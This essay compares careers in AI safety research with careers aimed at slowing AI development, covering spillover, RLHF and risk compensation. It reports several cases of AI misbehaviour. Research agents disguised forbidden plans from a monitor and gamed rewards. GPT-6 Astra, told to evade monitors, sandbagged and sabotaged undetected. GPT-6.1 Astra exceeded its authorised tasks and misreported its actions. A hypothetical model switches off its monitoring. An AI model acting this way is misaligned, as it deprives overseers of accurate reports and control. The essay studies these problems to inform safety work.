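# Slowing AI or Advancing Safety Research: How to Compare Careers That Reduce AI Risk

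## The two strategies and the careers that serve them

People who want to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly follow one of two strategies. The direct strategy is research that makes AI systems safer. The indirect strategy is to slow AI development so that others have more time to make it safe. "Buying time" means any lawful work meant to delay the arrival of dangerous AI systems. Both strategies now offer ordinary jobs, and most people can hold only one at a time.

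Two friends who share a worry about AI might choose different careers. One joins a research team and runs experiments to learn why language models sometimes mislead their users. The other works for a group that asks legislators to limit how fast companies may build more powerful models. The friends could agree completely about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about which career is the better use of a working life.

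A few terms recur in that disagreement. Capabilities are what AI systems can do, not how safely they do it. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time, and also the companies that build them. A pause is a halt to some defined kind of AI development. Pacing is milder, because development continues, but at a limited speed or only as safety conditions are met. The word spread in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to "pace the frontier". According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, he meant that development should slow enough for safety measures and independent evaluations to keep up.

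### Why some researchers expect catastrophe

The fear starts with how AI systems are trained. Developers use trial and error, rewarding the outputs they want, rather than writing out a system's behaviour line by line. *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky on Cold Takes, explains where this could lead. When the people who give the rewards are mistaken about a question, they reward the wrong answer, and so they may unintentionally train the system to deceive. A powerful system trained this way could steer towards outcomes nobody chose, much as a chess program steers towards checkmate. Karnofsky argues that such systems wouldn't need to be cleverer than people, because if companies ran enough copies throughout the economy, systems about as able as a capable human could together outnumber and out-resource humanity.

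Testing may not catch the problem in time. A system that behaves well is hard to distinguish from one that only appears to, and good behaviour while humans are in charge is weak evidence of how a system will behave once they are not. Each company also has a reason to deploy before its rivals do, while the evidence of danger is still ambiguous. Karnofsky presents all this as likely by default but not proven. He also worries that AI that works exactly as intended could give one country or company overwhelming power.

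### The jobs on each side

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, lists technical research, governance and policy, advocacy, security, hardware and China-related work among its AI career paths. It moved most of its effort to such careers in 2025 because its staff thought it plausible that companies would build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) by 2030. The table sorts the main kinds of job by the strategy they usually serve.

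| Work | What the person does | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Looks for training methods that leave a system without unintended aims | Direct |
| Interpretability research | Studies a model's internal workings to learn what drives its behaviour | Direct |
| Advocacy | Meets legislators, builds coalitions, organises volunteers, briefs journalists | Mostly indirect |
| Legislation | Drafts and reviews the text of bills | Mostly indirect |
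| Compute policy | Works on rules for making, selling and using the chips that AI needs | Mostly indirect |
| Treaty work | Designs international limits and ways to check that countries keep them | Indirect |
| Evaluations | Tests models for dangerous abilities or behaviour | Both |
| Information security | Keeps attackers from stealing models | Both |
| Policy teams inside AI companies | Write the company's safety rules and deal with governments | Both |

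A job title doesn't determine what the person holding it is trying to do, which is why the word "mostly" is there. In *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*, a review commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Dickens observes that policy work makes safety measures legally binding, slows AI development, or does both. California's SB-53, for example, requires frontier companies to publish their safety protocols, protect whistleblowers and report catastrophic incidents, and a company could do all of that without slowing down much. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* credits advocates with a crucial part in passing the law.

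Slowing AI is itself a broad category. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, counts three things under it: a lower speed of AI progress in general, a shift of effort from riskier to less risky research, and a halt to some category of work until there is strong confidence in its safety. The methods she has in mind are mostly mundane. They include persuading researchers and funders to stop pushing AI forward, restricting the supply of computing power, and getting laboratories to publish less of what helps their competitors. More recently 80,000 Hours has listed four candidates:

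- safety checkpoints, which apply once new models can hack, work unsupervised or build bioweapons
- limits on computing power
- a bar on using AI to create more powerful AI
- a pause on development altogether

Security work serves both strategies, because a thief who copies a model can deploy it without the developer's precautions and skip the years of work that went into building it. Someone on an AI company's policy team might write the rule that later holds back a dangerous model. But Dickens thinks AI companies' policy spending is mostly counterproductive, because they mostly lobby against safety regulation, and 80,000 Hours lists AI companies among the places where a person can do a lot of accidental harm.

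Evaluations blur the line between the two strategies most, because one result can serve both. Suppose a tester finds that, during a long task, an unreleased model switches off the software that monitors it. Alignment researchers learn something about how the model behaves and have a failure to fix. The managers who decide on the launch see the same result, and they may hold the model back for two months while engineers work on the problem. A law could tie testing more closely to release. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would require frontier developers to submit new models for testing of severe risks before deployment. Dickens would like rules that go further, requiring companies to stop training bigger systems when a specified warning sign appears, until they have put specified safeguards in place.

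Karnofsky makes a related point about safety standards in general, which he sees as partly a way to buy time and partly a way to change incentives, so that an AI project has to make progress on security and alignment to be profitable. On that view, asking which strategy a standards-writer is pursuing is a little artificial. The question still matters for the two friends, because their jobs mainly serve different strategies.

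### How the dispute began

For a long time, the indirect strategy had few defenders, even among people who thought AI might kill everyone. Grace, writing for the research group AI Impacts in December 2022, recalled that this community had "dismissed and ignored" proposals to actively slow AI, although it broadly agreed that people shouldn't speed AI up. She suspected this was because people who heard "slow down AI" pictured sabotage or a utopian agreement among all nations, because many had friends at AI companies and disliked the thought of working against them, and because others thought nobody could hold back technological progress.

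This is one person's view of the community, as Grace acknowledges. She also grants that people had seriously considered some forms of slowing under other names, such as plans for companies to coordinate once they are ready to deploy dangerous systems. Her complaint was that few would consider slowing AI now, as a goal in its own right.

At about the same time, a pair of essays framed the matter as a career question. The second, *Ways to buy time*, restates the first essay's claim that, on the margin, more alignment researchers should work on buying time instead of technical research. "On the margin" means the claim is about where the next few people should go, so someone can accept it and still believe that most of the field should stay where it is.

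By September 2026 the idea had reached the heads of the AI companies, and some of the companies had begun to delay parts of their own work. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei on the need to pace the frontier, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. However, the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission said he would be deeply suspicious of any request by AI companies for an antitrust exemption to coordinate on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Based on Asianet Newsable's account, the talks then under way among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seemed to be more about cooperating on safety than about agreeing to slow down together.

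### How many people do each kind of work

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers are in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical AI safety, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. The author listed organisations and made what amounted to an informed guess at the staff of each, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. The estimate leaves out people at AI companies who work on safety only some of the time, and the author conceded to a reader that the search had missed some organisations. The same author's earlier count, for 2022, was 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers, but some of the apparent growth since then comes from a longer list of organisations.

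Advocates make up a small part of the 500. Dickens cites an estimate by Jason Green-Lowe, based on LinkedIn data, of three governance researchers for every governance advocate. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* puts the figure for US AI safety at about 3.6 researchers per advocate. If those ratios held for all 500 people, about 110 to 125 would be advocates. This estimate is crude because it applies a US ratio to a worldwide total, and some of those advocates want transparency laws and have no particular wish to slow AI. Still, it fits with a survey mentioned by 80,000 Hours, in which AI safety leaders called advocacy the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance.

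The AI companies do not publish comparable figures. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked for them, and when the companies declined, she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm. Her column, which Mint also ran as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and it counted generously, including temporary fellows and participants in bug bounty programs. Three of the companies said the result was too low. Anthropic said the count of 119 for its own staff materially understated the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI.

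Adding the 373 to the 600 would be misleading because the two counts overlap and Glass.ai defines safety more broadly, including work to protect users' mental health as well as work to prevent catastrophe.

Capabilities workers are even harder to count, and there seems to be no clean figure. Subtracting the 373 from the 11,000 leaves more than 10,600 people, but many of them sell software or draft contracts. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. If the existing staff of all four companies had a similar mix, they would include roughly 800 to 1,300 researchers, some of them working on safety.

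That calculation probably gives too low a number. Vacancies don't show how many people a company already employs, and the engineers who keep the training computers running advance capabilities too, as researchers do. The capabilities workforce at these four companies could therefore be anywhere from about 1,000 to about 10,000 people, not counting other AI companies, chip designers or universities. The number is also changing quickly. Stephanie Palazzolo of *The Information* puts Anthropic's staff at around 3,000 in May 2026, up from roughly 300 in December 2023. Such a wide range matters particularly for the indirect strategy, because a person who hopes to slow AI is trying to offset the work of these people.

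### What a comparison needs

Judging which of the two friends chose better requires three estimates that headcounts don't provide: how much good success would do (V), how likely success is now (p), and how much one more person changes that likelihood (Δp). The expected good a person does by taking the job is V × Δp.

The present likelihood of success, p, limits how much anyone can add, although it doesn't appear in the product. If success is nearly certain already, even a brilliant recruit can add little. People may also look at p and mistake the average contribution so far for what one more person would add. Suppose 600 safety researchers have together raised the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 12 percentage points, an average of 0.02 points each. The 601st will probably add less, since others have already taken up the most promising projects, though someone with a scarce skill might add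 more.

Dickens tentatively suggests, writing about a different cause, that the value of additional effort may fall in proportion to the effort already invested. If that held here, a newcomer among 120 advocates would do five times as much good as a newcomer among 600 researchers, all else being equal. But the two jobs also differ in how they reduce risk. A researcher has to find a method that works and that companies adopt, while a campaigner has to cause a delay, and much of a delay's value depends on what researchers do with it. Δp can also be negative. 80,000 Hours warns that one badly run meeting with a legislator's staff can lead other groups to lose access or credibility, and a safety researcher can do harm if the methods she discovers turn out to make AI systems more capable.

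## The case for safety research, and whether it speeds up AI

A delay gives people time, but it doesn't make any AI system safe. If a law holds back the most dangerous systems for five years and nobody learns how to control them in the meantime, the world faces the same danger five years later. This is the simplest argument for the direct strategy, and tlevin (2022) turned it into career advice in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*. ("EAs" are effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money.) Policy work and community-building can achieve a lot, tlevin wrote, but their impact depends on technical researchers solving the problem at some point.

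That seems right, but it only shows that somebody has to do the research, not that the next person should. The dependence is also mutual, since a solution is of little use if it arrives after the dangerous system. In May 2023 tlevin withdrew the conclusion because governance had come to look more tractable and alignment research less so, but still stood by much of the reasoning.

The field is also small. For each technical safety researcher, there are between two and seventeen capabilities workers at the four leading companies, depending on who counts as a capabilities worker. Because the field is young, a newcomer may well find a good problem that nobody has taken up. 80,000 Hours' career review *AI safety technical research* rates the work as moderately tractable, with high uncertainty.

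Another advantage of safety research is that researchers only have to find a method once. A developer in Shenzhen can use a training technique published in London at almost no cost and without anyone signing a treaty. A delay has to be maintained, because a legislature can repeal a law and a company can change its mind. However, 80,000 Hours argues that a technical solution helps in practice only if it leaves the system useful enough to compete with less safe ones and keeps working as systems improve. But a safety method that companies can adopt without losing money may well make them money, which would also give them a reason to build more.

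80,000 Hours also lists drawbacks of this career. Jobs are concentrated in a few places, mainly the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and are hard to get, partly because the field is short of managers. Applicants need strong quantitative skills. Good technical solutions may be very hard to find, and researchers disagree so much about what could work that anyone in the field can probably find a colleague who thinks their project is useless. 80,000 Hours calls the risk of doing harm the most important drawback, since some of those colleagues may think the project makes catastrophe more likely. Even so, it thinks this may be the best career for people well suited to it.

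### What safety research has lately achieved

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could find training methods that remove specific kinds of bad behaviour. The study, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, covered ten kinds, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

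For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published literature. Five more agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results, and submitted the code to a monitor. The monitor checked for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying the behaviour of a stronger model. If it approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). The agents could read one another's results and build on them.

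The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

If a model's score rises from 0.40 to 0.85 on a test where 1 is perfect, it has closed 75% of the gap to a perfect score (0.45/0.60). Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve. They also excluded any method that clearly lowered the model's performance on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

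According to Anthropic, the agents improved the models on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The top-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The gains also showed up for almost every failure in Petri, an auditing tool that uses simulated conversations to draw out a model's bad behaviour.

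Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 human researchers. The researchers had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had published on at least one of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours. Running a team of five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 in model fees, not counting the chips used for training, while one researcher's eight hours cost up to $1,200.

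This comparison favours the agents. They could try about 150 methods and keep the best, whereas the humans submitted an idea and never saw how it did. The scoring rule added to the humans' disadvantage, because one lagging benchmark brings the whole score to zero and they couldn't see which one to fix. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Anthropic's announcement gives 85% for the agents on deception and 20% for the humans, but the 20% is an average over six researchers' methods. The agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as direct either. They see it as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose what to measure, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

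Perhaps more surprisingly, human guidance didn't help. Thirty runs that started with a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction.

In a further test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had the full training. This is one early experiment on the ten failures Sonnet 5 was told to fix, so it doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of that training. Still, a weaker model made real progress in aligning a stronger one, and many plans for aligning future systems rely on weaker models being able to do this.

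Agents in the August study sometimes cheated. Of 1,601 methods, the monitors flagged 39, or 2.4%. In most of these cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score through random variation, but in eight an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The monitor was the same model as the agents, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour a few months earlier, in an experiment where agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. According to OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, those agents recovered 97% of the performance gap and discovered ways to game the reward.

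These results make the direct strategy look more productive, because much alignment research on well-measured failures may soon be cheap. But they also suggest that an additional human researcher adds less on those failures than on problems that nobody can yet measure. Chen and colleagues say that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or rare, and that others may appear only after days of independent work, which makes experiments on them slow. They worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. The study's title also seems to have become more careful. It was first *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later version drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures.

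### Where it falls short

A few weeks later, on 3 September, OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch of its model GPT-6 Astra. The overview described Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. The overview also reported that Astra had become harder to monitor.

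This monitoring relies on the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers or acts. A second system reads this text for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there, and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. In the model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, OpenAI calls the decline in monitorability "substantial". OpenAI added that most of the evidence comes from tests in which people told the model to hide, and that it had seen no sign of messages concealed in ordinary-looking text.

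In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), attributes the trend to several causes. He says the company tries not to train the chain of thought directly, so that a model has no incentive to hide things there. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and smarter even when they write no reasoning down.

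The design of the models may make the problem worse. Astra uses looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work before it produces any words. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. If other companies copy the technique and take it further, future models could reason in a way that people can't read at all.

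On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early, a fault that OpenAI calls "model laziness". Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off, because the persistence that helps an agent overcome obstacles can also lead it to exceed its limits.

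Less than four weeks before, OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for staying within its authorised scope. So at least one improvement in alignment didn't survive the next round of development, which weakens the argument that a method only has to be found once. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI plans to find the cause and to use training that rewards the correct behaviour. This may well work. Pachocki thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. People on both sides of the career debate could cite his view, because it implies that the research is badly needed and that it isn't keeping up.

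### How safety research could speed up AI

The main objection to the direct strategy is spillover, the unintended contribution of safety research to capabilities. It can happen in several ways.

The most direct argument that safety research speeds up AI is that a method which makes a model do what people want also makes it easier to sell. Customers have little use for a model that ignores instructions, however clever it is. GPT-6.1 Astra is a current example, since the same fix that would keep it within its permissions would also turn it into a product.

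Safety tools can also help engineers make models more capable. An engineer who learns from interpretability research why a model fails at arithmetic can more easily improve its arithmetic. Nate Soares, a long-standing supporter of this research, has said that interpretability researchers should keep their work private if it could significantly advance capabilities. The agents in the August study raise a similar concern. The system that Chen and colleagues built proposes training methods and keeps those that raise a score. Anthropic has released it for anyone to use, and someone could presumably replace the safety benchmarks with tests of programming skill.

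Finally, a company can use a safety gain to deploy faster. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from July in which staff saw failures that existing tests had missed, during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, then restored it in limited form after turning the incidents into new tests, improving the model's alignment and adding monitoring of whole sequences of actions. The safety work probably made the model less dangerous, but it also allowed OpenAI to end the pause. Pachocki expects that confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit general AI progress. If he is right, anyone who improves monitoring is removing one of the things that now slow AI down.

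He also writes that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". In one of his examples, AI progress helped safety research rather than the reverse, because chain-of-thought monitoring only became possible once companies had built models that reason in words. His other example is the one critics of safety research cite most often.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

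In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare or rate a model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict these judgments, and train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers worried about catastrophic risk did much of the early work on RLHF. They wanted a way to teach an AI system goals that nobody could write down exactly. OpenAI later used the method in ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022 and which, by one estimate, had 100 million monthly users two months later.

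In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He argued that RLHF made little difference to the commercial value of AI at the time, because imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, worked nearly as well. He also argued that other people would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more important, and that leaving it alone would at best have created an overhang, a stock of unused methods that allows a sudden jump when somebody takes them up. In general, he expected safety researchers to cause only a small part of capabilities progress, since they are few and aren't trying to speed it up, but he allowed that the details of a particular case could overturn that expectation. He also rejected the idea that any progress on RLHF is progress on alignment.

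The discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* contains a rare attempt to estimate how much safety research speeds up AI. One critic guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that most of its success came from RLHF. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, which would make the $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. A defender of the research accepted that range and estimated that such an increase might bring artificial general intelligence forward by one or two weeks. The defender thought it would probably have been delayed by one to four weeks if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

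The critic thought this estimate was too low, because money that follows ChatGPT probably goes more directly into general AI than most investment does, and so might count for three to five times as much. The critic also raised the estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% after seeing user growth figures. Together, these adjustments increase the defender's estimate of the speed-up from one or two weeks to about one to three and a half months.

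Three and a half months is the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, though, and safety researchers are responsible for only part of it. Their share depends on how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF, and on how likely it is that nobody else would have supplied the method at about the same time. If each answer is one half, their share is less than four weeks. All of these numbers are guesses, and they leave out the critic's main worry, a small chance that ChatGPT permanently changed the race between companies.

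The evidence on how much RLHF mattered to the product is messy. OpenAI trained one earlier model on the answers that human reviewers rated highest and trained its successor with full RLHF, but comparing the two may not isolate the effect of RLHF, because the successor may also have learned from different data. Critics pointed to the chatbot that Microsoft launched for its Bing search engine in early 2023, which behaved so badly that one of them called it economically unviable. Microsoft had supposedly trained it without RLHF, but that was an outsider's guess. Other commenters thought that ChatGPT had caught on mainly because it was free and easy to use.

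The two sides also disagreed about what would have happened without the safety researchers. The defender argued that the team that built ChatGPT would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway. The critic replied that John Schulman, who led the team, cared about safety and might have worked on something else if somebody had made a strong argument that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercialisation. Another commenter thought the defence undermined itself, because if others would have done the same work anyway, Christiano's contribution was neutral at best. The reply was that doing something sooner and differently does matter, and that one then has to weigh the harm against the good.

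Pachocki, writing from inside OpenAI three years later, calls RLHF "key to training early AI assistants". This counts against the claim that it made little commercial difference, although it doesn't show how soon an alternative would have arrived. RLHF seems to have sped AI up, as its critics said, but Christiano's side seems right that the effect was probably weeks or a few months, not years. Whether the speedup was worth it depends on how much RLHF helped safety, which is just as hard to measure. RLHF gave researchers a way to shape a model's behaviour, but it has the weakness Karnofsky described, which is that people sometimes reward the wrong answer.

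### Do safety scores measure safety?

*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues, approached the same problem by testing whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. They collected the results of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used principal component analysis to find the single scale that best accounted for the differences among the models. Each model's position on that scale was its capabilities score. They then checked how closely the ranking of models by this score matched the ranking on each safety benchmark.

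Scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked general ability. For example, scores on tests of whether models avoid common misconceptions or share ordinary moral judgements mostly rose as models became more capable. A company could thus make its models bigger and present the higher scores as progress in safety, which is what the title refers to. But resistance to jailbreaks had little to do with general ability, and more capable models looked more dangerous on tests of knowledge useful for building weapons. Ren and colleagues recommended that safety researchers concentrate on properties that don't improve automatically as models become more capable.

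A correlation across models can't prove spillover, the claim that safety research raises capabilities, though people sometimes cite this one as proof. It suggests that better capabilities raise some safety scores. The connection to spillover is more indirect, in that someone who works to improve one of the highly correlated scores may end up doing capabilities research under another name, and may add little that ordinary progress wouldn't have brought.

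The models in that study are now several generations old, and later work gives a more mixed picture. In 2025 Ren and others published MASK, a benchmark that separates lying from being mistaken, and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. The August 2026 study shows that targeted training can greatly raise safety scores while general ability stays roughly the same. But its capability check only rejected methods that made the models less capable, so some of the methods that passed may have made them more capable. OpenAI's two recent models go against the 2024 correlations. Both became more capable, but GPT-6 Astra also became harder to monitor and GPT-6.1 Astra became less honest about its actions. If this continues, ordinary progress in AI won't improve these properties, and researchers who work on them are less likely to be duplicating that progress.

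### When better safety knowledge leads to more risk

Even safety research that can't help make AI more capable could backfire if developers respond by taking more risk. Economists call this risk compensation. In a 1975 paper, Sam Peltzman argued that drivers responded to mandatory safety equipment by driving less carefully. A toy model with invented numbers shows when something similar could happen with AI.

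Suppose a developer chooses how much AI to deploy, x. Each unit earns one unit of profit and carries some danger, k, so the chance of avoiding disaster is e^(−kx). If a disaster happens, the developer loses its profit and a further amount, L. Its expected payoff is

e^(−kx) · x − (1 − e^(−kx)) · L

The developer does best by choosing x = 1/k − L, or by deploying nothing if that number is negative. When it does deploy, kx equals 1 − kL, so the chance of disaster is 1 − e^(−(1 − kL)). Safety research lowers k, which raises 1 − kL and therefore the chance of disaster. The table shows this for L = 10, first for a developer that can deploy as much as it likes, and then for one limited to 10 units by a lack of chips or by law.

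| Danger per unit (k) | Amount deployed, no limit | Chance of disaster | Amount deployed, limit of 10 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 39% | 10 | 39% |
| 0.02 | 40 | 55% | 10 | 18% |
| 0.01 | 90 | 59% | 10 | 10% |

Every improvement in safety makes disaster more likely when there is no limit on deployment, because the developer goes from caution to deploying on a huge scale. With the limit, only the first improvement makes disaster more likely, and later ones make it less likely. Safety research therefore increases the risk only if the developer notices the danger, holds back because of it, and has room to expand once the danger falls. If the developer ignores the danger and already deploys as much as it can, x doesn't change and safety research reduces the risk.

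People who think AI companies are racing recklessly should therefore worry least about risk compensation, since a reckless company has no caution to give up. The concern is more serious once companies hold models back for safety reasons, as some did in 2026. If OpenAI's researchers fix GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its permissions, OpenAI will presumably release that model or a successor sooner.

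How bad this is depends on what the company's safety tests measure. If a company releases a model whenever its estimated risk falls below a fixed threshold, better safety methods lead to earlier releases, but each release is about as risky as before if the estimate is accurate. If a method improves the test results more than it improves the model's safety, the company releases a model that is more dangerous than it believes. Researchers who train models to do well on benchmarks should probably worry about this more than about the usual kind of spillover. Chen and colleagues tried to guard against it by hiding one benchmark from the agents, though they concede that all their tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use.

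The toy model also leaves out rival developers, assumes that the developer knows how dangerous its systems are, and ignores any good the additional AI does. It counts only the developer's own losses. If the law made the developer liable for everyone else's losses too, L would be much larger, and the developer would wait for much better safety methods before deploying anything.

### What fear of spillover costs

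Some researchers have responded to these worries by keeping their work secret or avoiding certain topics. *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, an essay with a deliberately mocking title, argues that this has gone too far. It says that almost anything can seem to speed up AI if one follows the consequences far enough, and that the alignment community was becoming paralysed as a result. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, decided in 2018 to keep most of its results private by default. The essay quotes someone involved who later concluded that "we were overly cautious" and should have shared more.

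The essay argues that secrecy slows safety research and keeps safety methods from the people who build frontier systems. The most promising safety topics may also be the most likely to advance capabilities, because learning how to build an aligned general intelligence involves learning something about how to build a general intelligence. Someone who avoids every topic with implications for capabilities could end up with topics that matter little for safety. The essay suggests that people avoid such work partly out of fear, which leads them to treat a vague chance of doing harm as plausible and an equally vague chance of doing good as wishful thinking.

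This is a fair warning, but the essay doesn't estimate how much time the caution gains. In a long reply, one commenter accepts many of the drawbacks but still argues for deciding case by case. The commenter considers silence clearly better in one situation, when an idea is correct and people will inevitably discover it on the way to general AI. A safety researcher can keep such an idea private until somebody else publishes it, and only then publish the safety work that builds on it. The commenter also admits to finding these decisions stressful and never knowing whether they were right.

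Convergence Analysis, a research group, has advised people to prefer research areas without applications to capabilities, or at least the safer topics within an area like interpretability. The table is a rough attempt to identify these. It separates usefulness to the product from the effect on release dates, because some kinds of research do well on one and badly on the other.

| Kind of research | Does it make AI more capable or easier to sell? | Does it bring releases forward? |
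|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow instructions and preferences | Often | Often |
| Interpretability | Sometimes, by helping engineers find faults | If companies rely on it to approve models |
| Monitoring and control (preventing harm even from a misaligned model) | Rarely | Often, when doubts about monitoring are holding a model back |
| Tests for dangerous abilities and behaviour | Rarely, though a test can become a training target | Usually the reverse, when a model fails |
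| Estimating the chance of very rare failures | Rarely | Depends on the estimate |
| Mathematical theory of safe systems | Rarely in the short term | Not soon |

Tests for dangerous abilities look like the safest choice on both counts, because they don't help companies sell products and a failed test is a reason to wait. But a test doesn't fix the fault it finds, and if everybody chose their work by this table, nobody would develop the training methods that a delay is meant to allow time for. Exposure to spillover is a drawback to weigh against what a project could achieve, so a researcher with a strong idea for keeping an agent within its permissions should probably pursue it even though companies would pay for the result.

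## The case for slowing AI to buy time

Someone who delays dangerous AI by a year gives everyone in the safety field another year to work, whereas joining a safety team adds one person's work. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez based an essay on this comparison in November 2022 and concluded that many alignment researchers were in the wrong job. A few months earlier, they had been encouraging nearly every technical person they met to work on the core problems of alignment.

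They now recommended that 40% to 60% of alignment researchers work on buying time, up from the roughly 20% they thought already did. They wanted the share among people who recruit for the field to rise from about 10% to between 20% and 40%. By their rough calculation, an hour spent buying time would yield 1.5 to 5 hours of research.

Besides the extra year for everyone, Larsen and colleagues gave three reasons to buy time. First, extra time is most valuable just before dangerous systems arrive. Second, many people are better suited to buying time than to alignment research, where a few exceptional people were expected to do most of the good. Third, efforts to buy time can also make companies worry about catastrophe, and a worried company will probably cooperate more with its rivals, move staff into safety work and accept the drawbacks of safer methods. Larsen and colleagues didn't expect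 companies to do this by default. If OpenAI or DeepMind built artificial general intelligence within a few years, they thought there was only about a 20% chance that it would use any given technique on a list of known safety techniques.

Their plan was to make people at AI companies more worried and give them something specific to do about it. They suggested talks and retreats with company researchers, tests that might persuade a company to hold back a dangerous model, and papers that demonstrate theoretical dangers in real systems. One paper they admired showed that an AI agent can appear to learn one goal while learning another. A researcher who took their advice might keep running experiments, but would choose the ones most likely to change a company's mind.

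Under this broad definition, the field may already have reached the essay's target. One commenter estimated that close to half of the alignment community was already buying time, since safety staff at AI companies can help persuade managers not to release a model. The commenter added that the skills the essay listed for buying time, such as designing experiments and building on other people's ideas, are those of a good experimental researcher, and that alignment research needs such people too.

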